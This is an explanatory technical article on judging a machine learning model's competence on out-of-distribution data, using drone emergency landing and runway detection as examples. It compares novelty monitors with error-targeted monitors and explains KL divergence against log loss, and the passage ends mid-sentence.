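# Measuring a Model's Competence on Out-of-Distribution Data: KL Divergence and Downstream Utility

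## What does it mean for a model to be competent on unfamiliar data?

A machine learning model learns to make predictions from examples, and it usually does well on new cases of the same kind. Engineers check this by holding back some examples during training and testing the model on them afterwards. Once deployed, the model may receive inputs from another season, another city, or a camera with a scratched lens. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Some models handle OOD data well and others fail badly, so operators need a measure of performance to judge whether a model is still competent. A generic measure scores only the prediction, regardless of how it is used. Downstream utility is the value of what happens when a system acts on the prediction, and a model can do well on one measure and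 badly on the other.

A delivery drone may have to make an emergency landing in a city. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, designed a system for this situation. A vision model assigns every pixel of a camera image to one of eight categories, including road, building, tree and low vegetation. The software then rules out any spot with a road, car or building inside a safety perimeter, ranks the rest by hazard, and picks one for the drone to fly to before it opens a parachute. The team found no errors in these later steps when they used correct labels for the training images, so the safety of the chosen spot depends largely on the vision model. That model learned from 200 images, taken about 50 metres above the ground. If none of them shows fog at dusk and a motor fails on a foggy evening, the model will have to label conditions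 it never saw in training.

### How the data can change

Let x be an input (here the image), y the correct output (the true labels), and f the trained model, which predicts f(x). The training examples are pairs (x, y) drawn from a distribution P_train, with density p_train. The pairs that the drone encounters in service come from P_test, with density p_test. A distribution shift is any difference between P_train and P_test, and shifts are usually named according to which part of the distribution changes.

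In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. The position paper *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images and is then used at night. In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, as when a company takes its pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians, who look much like those in the training data. In a concept shift, the relation between x and y changes. For example, when the drone's actuators wear out, the same command produces a different motion, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes inaccurate.

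Label shift can make a good model worse. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) works through a case with two classes that are equally common in training but split 80 to 20 in deployment. The best cut-off between the classes moves towards the rarer one, so a classifier that keeps the old cut-off makes avoidable errors.

The same authors complained that the field used one term for several concepts and several terms for the same concept, and their own definitions have not ended the inconsistency. They reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label, such as fraud detection, where a customer's behaviour determines whether there has been fraud. In a photograph, the label arguably causes the input, because the scene determines the pixels, so the day-to-night example would not qualify. Hodge, Paterson and Habli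 (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, still use that example for covariate shift, and they illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class rather than a change in how common the existing classes are.

Measuring concept shift means comparing p_train(y | x) with p_test(y | x) at the same x. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this comparison has no definite answer where service inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region in which training inputs can occur. No training pair has such an x, so p_train(y | x) could take any value there. They address this with optimal transport, which matches two distributions while keeping the matched points as close together as possible overall. They pair each service input mainly with training inputs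 near it and compare the labels across the pairs. The drone's operator worries most about very dark images. If those images are darker than every training image, the training distribution can't determine whether night flight is a covariate shift alone or a concept shift as well.

### Comparing populations, or trusting one model

Sinha and colleagues note that there is "no generally-agreed-upon precise definition" of OOD data, and they describe two ways of thinking about it. The distributional-shift view compares populations and suits questions about averages, such as how much a detector's expected error rises when a whole fleet starts flying at night. The functional-uncertainty view concerns the region where people can rely on the individual predictions of a particular trained model f, which they call the domain of competence of f.

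The two views differ even when P_test equals P_train, because a model can still fail on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly covered. A distribution shift makes the model more likely to receive inputs outside its domain of competence, but an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause an error.

In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) use a simulation to show that models can differ in competence on the same unfamiliar data. They generated aerial images of a city in clear conditions and with heavy dust, fog, rain, snow or falling maple leaves, and trained one object detector on each of the six sets. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). On new images of the conditions each was trained on, the clear-weather detector scored 0.68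 and the others scored 0.67 to 0.73. All six were then tested on the same three sets of mixed weather, unlike anything in their training. On one set, the clear-weather detector scored 0.31 while the others scored 0.55 to 0.57. On another, it scored 0.15 while the others scored 0.31 or 0.32. The mixed-weather images were OOD for every detector, so that fact alone could not have identified the weakest one.

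Comparing populations has also become harder in practice. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, a later paper with the same first author, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) ask what OOD could mean for a robot whose components learned from internet-scale data that its builders can rarely inspect. They want uncertainty estimates that are relevant to what the robot is doing.

Unlike the distributional view, that request requires a way to score the model's output f(x) on an image. Whether P_test differs from P_train depends only on the two distributions, but "evaluating competence requires a measure of test-time performance", as the 2022 paper puts it. The paper gives two examples. One is generic: the KL divergence between the probabilities that f assigns to the possible labels and the true probabilities p_test(y | x), which is the average extra penalty for predicting with the model's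 probabilities instead of the true ones. The other is the drone's landing performance.

The paper mentions KL divergence and landing performance together in a single sentence and does not develop the comparison, but measuring them requires very different things. An analyst could in principle compute the KL divergence for a model that has never been used on a drone, given the true probabilities, which nobody observes directly. Measuring landing performance requires a drone, the rest of its software and a place to land, and anyone can then observe the result.

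### The domain of competence

Once someone has chosen a loss and a tolerance, the definition is short. Let L(f, x) be the loss of model f on input x, averaged over p_test(y | x) where the same input can go with several outcomes, and let τ be the tolerance. The domain of competence is

D(f) = { x : L(f, x) < τ }.

For the generic example, L is the KL divergence at x. *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) gives a closely related definition for classifiers, in which a model is competent at an input if its error there is below a tolerance δ. The user picks both δ and the error function. A classifier's confidence, in the usual sense of the probability that its top label is right, is the special case where the error is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

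The freedom to choose matters a good deal. Suppose the drone photographs a patch of tree canopy at dusk, and the model gives probability 0.45 to low vegetation, 0.40 to tree and 0.15 to road. The hazard in the last row uses Guerin and colleagues' scale, where a spot containing any road, car or building scores 1, pure low vegetation scores 0, and pure canopy scores 0.5 because nobody can see what is underneath. The tolerances are illustrative.

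| Loss | Value on this patch | Tolerance | Competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label wrong (1) or right (0) | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Log loss, −ln 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Log loss, −ln 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.5 | No |
| Forbidden surface taken for a permitted one (1) or not (0) | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| True hazard of landing there | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

Every row has the same picture and the same model output. Even the two rows about landing have different results, because a tree is a permitted place to land, but the worst one.

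The choice of score also changes how real detectors rank. Ngu and colleagues then added rules that discard detections likely to be wrong. On the set where the clear-weather detector had scored 0.31, the rules raised its precision from 0.35 to 0.62, slightly above the other five. Its recall was 0.25, against 0.49 or more for the others. An operator who cares only about false alarms would rank that detector first, but one who cares about missed pedestrians would not use it.

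Safety engineers also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they promise that the system will be safe. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how it differs from what a model has learned. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain of a car made for Europe, whereas a rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may have seen too few pictures to learn it. The model can also fail to recognise a sign that falls within the familiar data, because the training settings that gave the best overall score left a gap in what it learned. The domain of competence depends on the loss at each input, so neither the design domain nor the spread of the training data can substitute for it.

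### From the model to the whole system

Sinha and colleagues mainly argue that roboticists should care about the competence of the whole machine. In their best example, a drone's detector misses either a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed or a nearby tree. A score that counts missed detections treats these mistakes alike, but missing the tree is far more likely to cause a crash. Speed also matters, because when the drone is flying fast, a miss on a single image can make it impossible to avoid the obstacle. Sinha and colleagues therefore call for "goal-oriented measures of uncertainty", which would trace an error through the decision-making software to its effect on the system's performance.

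With log loss, the score depends only on the image and the true label. If the loss is instead based on landing or collision, the score also depends on the drone's speed and position and on the software that acts on the prediction, so the domain of competence has to be a set of conditions that includes more than the image.

Competence also has to extend over time. Consecutive images from a night flight are similar, so if the detector misses something in one image because of darkness, it will probably do so again in the next. Occasional misses may be tolerable where a run of them is not, and Sinha and colleagues leave open how many in a row the drone can survive. The drone's behavior also affects which inputs it receives. If its models of other aircraft come from slow, cautious flights, aggressive flying will take it into situations where those models are dangerously inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues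 therefore want a description of the domain of competence that the drone's planner, which chooses its path, can use to stay inside that domain.

The paper describes itself as a research agenda and supports all this with examples, not experiments. The bird and the tree show that equal prediction errors can have unequal consequences, but finding out how often this matters in a working system would take empirical work. The paper still supports judging the model by itself, which it calls an important first step.

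Writers apply the word "task" both to what a model predicts and to what a robot is trying to do. From here on, "prediction task" means what the model predicts, and "use" means what the robot does with the prediction. In the emergency-landing system, the prediction task is labelling pixels, and the use is landing the drone. "Task" alone appears only where the context makes its meaning clear.

### Measure, estimator and threshold

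In flight, the drone has no true labels, so it cannot compute its own loss. It can only estimate the loss and act on that estimate. The measure defines what competence is. An estimator is a procedure that guesses the measure's value, or the chance that it is acceptable, when the true labels are unknown. A threshold is the value of the estimate at which the system acts differently. People often confuse these, for instance when they say that a model is incompetent on an image because its confidence fell below 0.9. The confidence is an estimate and 0.9 is a threshold, so the prediction may still have been good.

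In Rajendran and LeVine's definitions, the error function and the tolerance δ determine whether the model is truly competent at x, which is a yes-or-no fact. Their estimator, the ALICE score, approximates the probability that the model is competent. A separate threshold ε sets how high that probability must be before the user counts the model as competent.

Their experiments show how much estimators of the same measure can differ. They trained a small neural network so briefly that it classified only 12% of handwritten digits correctly, then tested how well different scores ranked the inputs on which it was competent above the others, with 1 as a perfect result. The network's own confidence was close to useless, scoring 0.05, while ALICE scored 0.999. For a well-trained version of the network, confidence was a fair guide to competence, scoring 0.989 to ALICE's 0.998.

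ALICE's designers deliberately gave it a bias of its own. The score includes an estimate of the probability that the input is in-distribution, and they set the contribution from the OOD case to zero, on the grounds that training data alone cannot show how the model will perform there. An input far from the training data therefore gets a low score even if the prediction is good. Because the low score comes from this cautious assumption, it does not show that the model is incompetent on that input.

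Tuning a threshold cannot make up for a poor model. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports that, on three activity-recognition benchmarks, uncertainty was useful for deciding when a robot should act, but only once the underlying model had reached a certain level of competence, which varied with the dataset. This suggests establishing competence first and then tuning the threshold to balance the risk of acting wrongly against the share of cases in which the robot acts.

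The right threshold depends on what the system does when it rejects the model's output. In the emergency-landing design, a runtime monitor (a component that checks during operation whether the model's output is reliable enough to use) evaluates the best candidate spot and, if it rejects that one, moves on to the next. If it rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens its parachute where it is. A stricter threshold reduces the risk of landing on a mislabelled road, but it also rejects good spots, and if no spots are left, the drone may be above a road when it opens its parachute.

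## Is an unfamiliar input a sign of incompetence?

A runtime monitor has no true labels during operation, so a common substitute is to check whether the input resembles the training data. A simple monitor of this kind needs no access to the model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a system that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a distribution to each property and marked off its extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. In flight, the monitor measures the same properties of each new image and rejects the image if any of them falls in an extreme range.

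This procedure does not depend on the runway model, so if an engineer replaced the model with a better one trained on the same images, the monitor would still reject the same inputs, including any that only the old model got wrong.

### Errors as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should target the model's errors directly. Three of them also designed the emergency-landing system. Let Ω(x) be the right answer for input x. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

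D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

Under a loss that counts only right and wrong answers, a model's domain of competence, D_f, is the set of inputs it answers correctly. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is the task of rejecting inputs outside D_f. Two models rarely make the same mistakes, so a perfect OMS monitor for one will usually be imperfect for the other. A perfect novelty detector rejects every input outside the training distribution, so it rejects the same inputs for every model trained on that distribution.

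An unfamiliar input is an imperfect sign that the model will be wrong. A novelty detector discards the model's output on such an input even when the output is right, which makes the system available less often. It also lets through errors on inputs much like the training data, which makes the system less safe. When an input belongs to a new class, such as a frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, the model has no right answer to give, so the detector's only possible mistake is to let the output through.

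It is also hard to say where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues progressively brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The first step visibly changes the images, but the model still classifies 80% of them correctly, and these results don't determine whether to call the images OOD. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks whether a combination of features missing from the training set is OOD even if the model handles it well. For example, two features might each take the value A or B, with every combination except B with B appearing in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) redefines "in-distribution" to cover the images on which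 the model's prediction matches what people expect, so its detectors also aim to flag the model's errors.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

To find out how much the mismatches matter, Guérin and colleagues took three standard image sets as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained only new classes, three contained test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. They tested two network architectures on each pair, for a total of 54 test cases.

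The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a novelty detector that never made a mistake. They measured the share of the model's errors that the detector caught. For new classes, the median share across 18 cases was below 93%, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also discarded many correct outputs.

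These shares depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and the result for new classes may make novelty detection look more useful than it would be in service. Suppose a model gets 630 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the model must get wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If it includes only 100, the detector catches 14%. A system that seldom receives images of new classes would be closer to the second case.

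Guérin and colleagues also scored six existing monitors, once on detecting novelty and once on detecting errors, and the results differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's internal features for its training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on novelty, so a developer who saw only the novelty scores would have missed its main advantage. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites other studies in which methods tuned for novelty detection were generally worse at detecting failures.

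Designing the monitor to catch errors also led to a small improvement in how it was built. A network usually gets a few of its own training images wrong, and those are poor examples of reliable output. When Guérin and colleagues left them out before drawing the boxes, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested both approaches in one system, a small object detector trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it, and about 20% of the images were errors.

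They then added three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range of approaches the engineers designed the system for. The second is the novelty monitor with the four image properties. The third is a version of Outside-the-Box that uses features from the model's own correct detections. The scores are a simplified form of monitor metrics based on safety returns. Every percentage is a share of all 2,212 images.

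| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Design conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-based | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the model's errors, but 31% of all images were ones the model got right and the monitors rejected anyway. Dario and colleagues stress that the gains from the separate monitors are nearly additive, and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

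However, any monitor that rejects enough images will catch some errors by chance. The novelty monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the model was wrong on 21% of those, compared with 20% of the whole test set. It caught errors on 4.1% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 3.9%. The model-based monitor rejected just over half as many images, and the model was wrong on 38% of them. So on ordinary test images, the four properties gave almost no information about where the model would fail.

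The team then corrupted the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three levels of severity. Under heavy fog, the model was wrong on 29% of the images, and the novelty monitor rejected nearly all of these. It also rejected about 94% of the images the model got right, or 67% of all images, which left almost none of the model's outputs usable.

Heavy noise raised the error rate to 82%, and the novelty monitor rejected every image. The model-based monitor missed errors on 77% of all images, and most of the few images it rejected were ones the model had got right. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the model, since whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. There may also be a simpler cause. The monitor inspects the features behind each box the model draws, so it may have nothing to inspect if the model misses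 the runway altogether.

The novelty monitor showed the opposite weakness under a milder corruption. Medium-severity frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, raised the model's error rate from 20% to 39%, but the monitor still rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as before the corruption. The blur left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges.

### Detectors that use the model's internals

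Many published detectors use the model's features or outputs instead of simple image properties, so their results can differ between models. Dario and colleagues classify all of these as OMS monitors, because an alarm could mean that the input is strange or that the model has misinterpreted an ordinary one. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways of scoring any detector, whatever signals it uses. Their usage is safer, because a detector with access to the model's internals may still miss the model's errors.

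*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such detectors can even be poor at recognising novelty. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. An output-based detector measures how unsure the model is about the label. Neither quantity determines whether the input came from another distribution. For example, a cat-or-dog classifier learns only the features that separate cats from dogs, so it may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has some of those features.

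Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped. A standard feature-distance detector ranked a random dog picture as more unusual than a random familiar picture 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), where guessing would give 50%. The reverse mistake, in which familiar inputs look unfamiliar, occurred with photographs containing several objects. Networks were unsure which label to choose, although the photographs came from the same distribution as the training data.

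Li and colleagues say that the detectors fail to find novelty, while Guérin and colleagues say that finding it would not be enough. An alarm on a photograph of several objects is a mistake by Li's standard, but it could be useful to an operator if the model is likely to pick the wrong object. By either standard, it is a failure when the network confidently calls a dog a cat.

One popular remedy is to train the model to be unsure on a sample of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes.

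Another remedy is to model the distribution of the inputs themselves and flag those with low probability. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example why an accurate model of the training data can be a poor detector. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, even though an input at −2 is about 400 times more likely under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one. If the model's mean μ moves far to the left, its density falls as x rises, and that ordering separates the two groups as well as possible. Detection therefore improves even as the KL divergence from the true familiar distribution to the model, μ²/2, grows without limit.

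*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks that shared an architecture but differed in training. A network's accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict how well unfamiliar inputs could be detected, averaged over 21 detection methods and eight unfamiliar datasets. Disagreement among several models is another common warning sign, but Valentin points out that linear models trained on slightly different samples tend to agree even far from the training data, where they may all be wrong.

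*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) directly compared novelty with accuracy on radar images. The team trained 50 copies of a network, differing only in their random starting weights, to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated images with heavy noise added. They examined four of the copies closely. Their detector flagged an image if its features were unusually far from those of the nearest reference image, with a threshold that flagged about 1% of familiar images.

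On simulated images without the noise, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of images, depending on the copy, yet the copies classified 91% to 99% correctly. On real radar images, it flagged only 16% to 32%, but accuracy was lower, at 69% to 87%. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the detector flagged the most images for copy D (96%), which also had the best accuracy (81%), while it flagged 88% for copy A, which classified only 26% correctly. That last set has only 114 images, but across all 50 copies, the share of flagged images also had almost no correlation with accuracy.

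On real images from the usual angle, a flag was a reason to trust an answer less, although most flagged answers were still right. The four copies were right on 52% to 78% of the flagged images and 76% to 92% of the others, and each copy did worse on the images flagged for it.

Models that process computer programs show a similar gap. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, tested five such models on programs whose syntactic structure differed from the training programs. Accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points on one set of Python programs and rose by 1.2 to 2.1 points on another. Nine detectors each had an average AUROC below 0.59 for this kind of shift, so they hardly detected it. The averages cover all the classification datasets, including some where the shift barely hurt performance,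 so they do not show how well the detectors worked on the worst-affected set.

Detection was much better when the models had to find code that matched a written description and the shift changed names and other tokens in the code. The models' ranking scores fell by 12 to 41 points, and one signal, the highest match between the description and any piece of code, detected the shift with an AUROC of 0.87. The models rank their results by the same kind of match. This case fits well with Shi and colleagues' suggestion that detection depends on whether the signal captures changes that matter to the task.

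### Novelty as a precaution

Scoring a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors requires labelled examples of the conditions in which the model might fail. Developers usually have some, and Guérin and colleagues argue that they should test monitors on them and include unfamiliar inputs. But an aircraft in service may encounter conditions that nobody tested. The model's error rate there is unknown, and a novelty alarm may be the only warning.

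Hodge and colleagues make a related argument from safety assurance. Engineers support a safety-critical system with a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The operator needs to know when the system leaves those conditions, because the safety case no longer applies even if the model still works. On this view, an unfamiliar input is a good reason for caution because the evidence for the model's competence doesn't cover it.

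Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that European aviation guidance covers monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They use "out-of-model-scope" differently from Guérin, for images in which the model fails to pick out the features it needs, such as runway edges. The model can miss those features and still produce a correct output by luck, so their term refers to a warning sign, while Guérin's refers to the error itself.

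Rejecting unfamiliar inputs discards more useful output when the model handles them well. Under heavy noise, the runway model was wrong on 82% of the images, so rejecting all of them lost little. Under heavy fog, it was right on 71%, so rejecting nearly all of them discarded most of its useful output. Dario and colleagues defend the novelty monitor as a precaution and accept its high rejection rate because such corruptions are rare. Their rarity reduces the average loss, but an aircraft in fog still loses its runway detector. The researchers also concede that their monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

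They recommend running the novelty monitor first, to remove badly corrupted images, and then the model-based monitor on the rest. The results under noise support that order. But an engineer deciding how strict to make the first monitor has to know how often this model fails on the images that monitor would remove, which requires measuring the model's errors on them.

### What counts as a correct detection

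*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that a classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a predicted steering angle is always off by some amount, so developers need to set a tolerance before they can count errors. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues used box overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. They required an overlap of 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5. A different threshold would change every monitor's scores.

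Even the stricter threshold can be loose for landing. Valentin and colleagues note that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and that misplacing its corners by more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Suppose a runway 3 kilometres away appears 20 pixels wide, and the model draws a box of the right height that is 17 pixels wide and lies inside the true one. The overlap is 0.85, so the detection counts as correct, but software that judged distance from the width alone would place the runway about 500 metres too far away. Whether that error spoils the landing depends on the aircraft's other instruments and on how soon a later image corrects the estimate, and box overlap measures neither.

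## What does KL divergence measure, and can it be computed?

KL divergence scores a model's probabilities directly, so it needs no cut-off, such as a box overlap of 0.7, to separate correct outputs from errors. Take a single input x, such as a foggy image of a possible landing spot. Let p(y) be the true probability of output y for that input at test time, and let q(y) be the model's probability. For a finite set of outputs,

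KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ],

where the sum covers every y with p(y) > 0.

In fog, many different scenes produce nearly the same image, and the true probability p(road) for a given spot is the share of those scenes that have a road there. This share can be between 0 and 1 even though, in any one scene, the spot either contains a road or doesn't.

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with the base-2 logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A divergence of 1 nat means the model's probability for the outcome that occurs is too low by a factor of about 2.7, taken as a geometric mean.

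The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over p gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0, and the left side is zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every y.

The order of p and q matters because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. If a road is present with probability 0.20 and the model gives it 0.01, KL(p‖q) is 0.43 nats, while KL(q‖p) is 0.18. If the model gives the road a probability of zero, KL(p‖q) is infinite because p still gives the road a positive probability. KL(q‖p) is only 0.22, since outcomes with q(y) = 0 add nothing to it. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive probabilities, so their KL divergence is finite but can still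 be very large.

### Why fog can raise log loss but not KL

Log loss is −ln q(y) for the outcome y that occurs. Its average over the true distribution splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is to someone who knows the true probabilities. No model can reduce it without information that x doesn't contain.

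The table applies this to images of a possible landing spot. The probabilities are illustrative, and the results are in nats and rounded.

| Image | True probability of no road | Model's probability | Log loss | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Foggy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Foggy | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.67 | 1.18 |

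A model with the right probabilities in both clear weather and fog has zero KL divergence in both, but its log loss is about twelve times as high in fog. A poor model has that same log loss in clear weather. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which log loss is very high even for a model trained perfectly on the test data.

An operator who uses log loss with a fixed tolerance may therefore judge a model incompetent when its loss is high only because of bad weather. Using KL divergence avoids that mistake, but a KL of zero in fog means only that the model's probabilities are right, and the drone still faces a 40% chance of a road.

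When engineers compare two models on the same inputs, entropy is the same for both and cancels out, so any difference in expected log loss is a difference in KL. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, trained image classifiers in two ways and tested both on pictures unlike the training set. Log loss was 2.9 with one method and 1.8 with the other, so the second method reduced average KL by about 1.1 nats, while accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%.

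Part of such a difference may come from general overconfidence, which engineers can often fix by rescaling a model's outputs with a single number. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) therefore uses half of the labelled test data to rescale each model, then compares log losses on the other half.

### Separating the two parts

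Judging one model's KL by itself, or comparing its KL in fog and in clear weather, requires the entropy as well. Test sets usually have one label per input. Averaging −ln q(y) over those labels estimates the log loss, but the labels alone do not determine how much of that loss is entropy.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that reads X-rays to explain why KL is hard to separate from entropy. The model gives many scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan in the group may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases, and the log loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That loss is all entropy in the first case and all KL in the second.

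A second, independent label for each scan settles the question, because the two labels disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and always agree on clear-cut ones.

Peterson and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each image a distribution of human labels that can stand in for p. A researcher can then calculate the entropy for each image and the KL divergence of any classifier on it. Ahdritz and colleagues found a mean entropy of 0.17 on this dataset.

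The human distribution is only an approximation. People's confusion about 32-by-32-pixel images may differ from the real frequency of each class among similar images. Sampling error also raises the estimated KL, by about 0.01 nats on average with 51 labels and two plausible classes.

Ahdritz and colleagues used half of CIFAR-10H to adjust a classifier so that it would estimate entropy separately from epistemic uncertainty. The estimates improved with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images where epistemic uncertainty dominated mostly showed objects from unusual angles or in tight crops, and people recognised them easily. People disagreed about the images where entropy dominated, most of which were of poor quality or ambiguous.

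Numerical predictions raise the same problem. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* that a model trained on one measurement per input can estimate only the total uncertainty, while two independent measurements let it separate noise from what the model fails to distinguish. Their proof assumes that the model's probabilities are right on average. Repeating a measurement is normal in a wind tunnel, which supplied some of their data, but many outcomes happen only once, such as a patient's medical history or a drone's landing from a given image.

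A simulator doesn't need repeated labels if its designers set the noise. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses artificial data in which every label is certain during training. At test time, labels become more random as one input feature increases, until all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and an experimenter can subtract it from the log loss. This shift changes the labels but not the inputs, so a fixed model gives the same probabilities as before, and its KL must rise if it started at zero. KL can stay at zero in fog only because the fog is visible in the image and the model can respond to it.

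The simplest approach is to assume that each input has one certain answer, y. Entropy is then zero, and KL equals −ln q(y). On the dusk photograph of tree canopy, where the model gave "tree" a probability of 0.40, both log loss and KL would be 0.92 nats. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) scores classifiers on CIFAR-10 by KL divergence from the ground truth. The assumption is harmless for clear pictures, but it makes all ambiguity count as model error. A classifier that reproduced the human label distributions exactly would still score about 0.17 on average against single labels drawn from them.

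### Two predictions, one landing spot

Position is continuous, so an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a drone's model predicts where the centre of a landing pad lies along one axis. Given the image, the true position follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_p = 0.1 m. The model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, and its mean is d = 0.3 m from the true mean. The divergence is

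KL(p‖q) = ln(σ_q/σ_p) + (σ_p² + d²)/(2σ_q²) − ½.

If the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m, KL is 0.10/0.02 − 0.5 = 4.5 nats. If it predicts 0.3 m, KL is ln 3 + 0.10/0.18 − 0.5, or about 1.15 nats. The wider prediction is much better by this measure because a 0.3 m error is quite likely under it. A controller that uses only the mean flies to the same spot with either prediction.

Other generic measures may treat these predictions differently. Total variation is half the total absolute difference between two distributions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It is also the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, so it is useful for bounding regret, the utility lost by acting on q instead of p. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted probability that the pad lies to the left of each point with the correct value, 0 or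 1, and adds up the squared differences along the axis, giving a score in metres. The table shows how far the expected CRPS exceeds that of a perfect prediction, and it adds a third model that has the right mean but predicts a standard deviation of 1 m.

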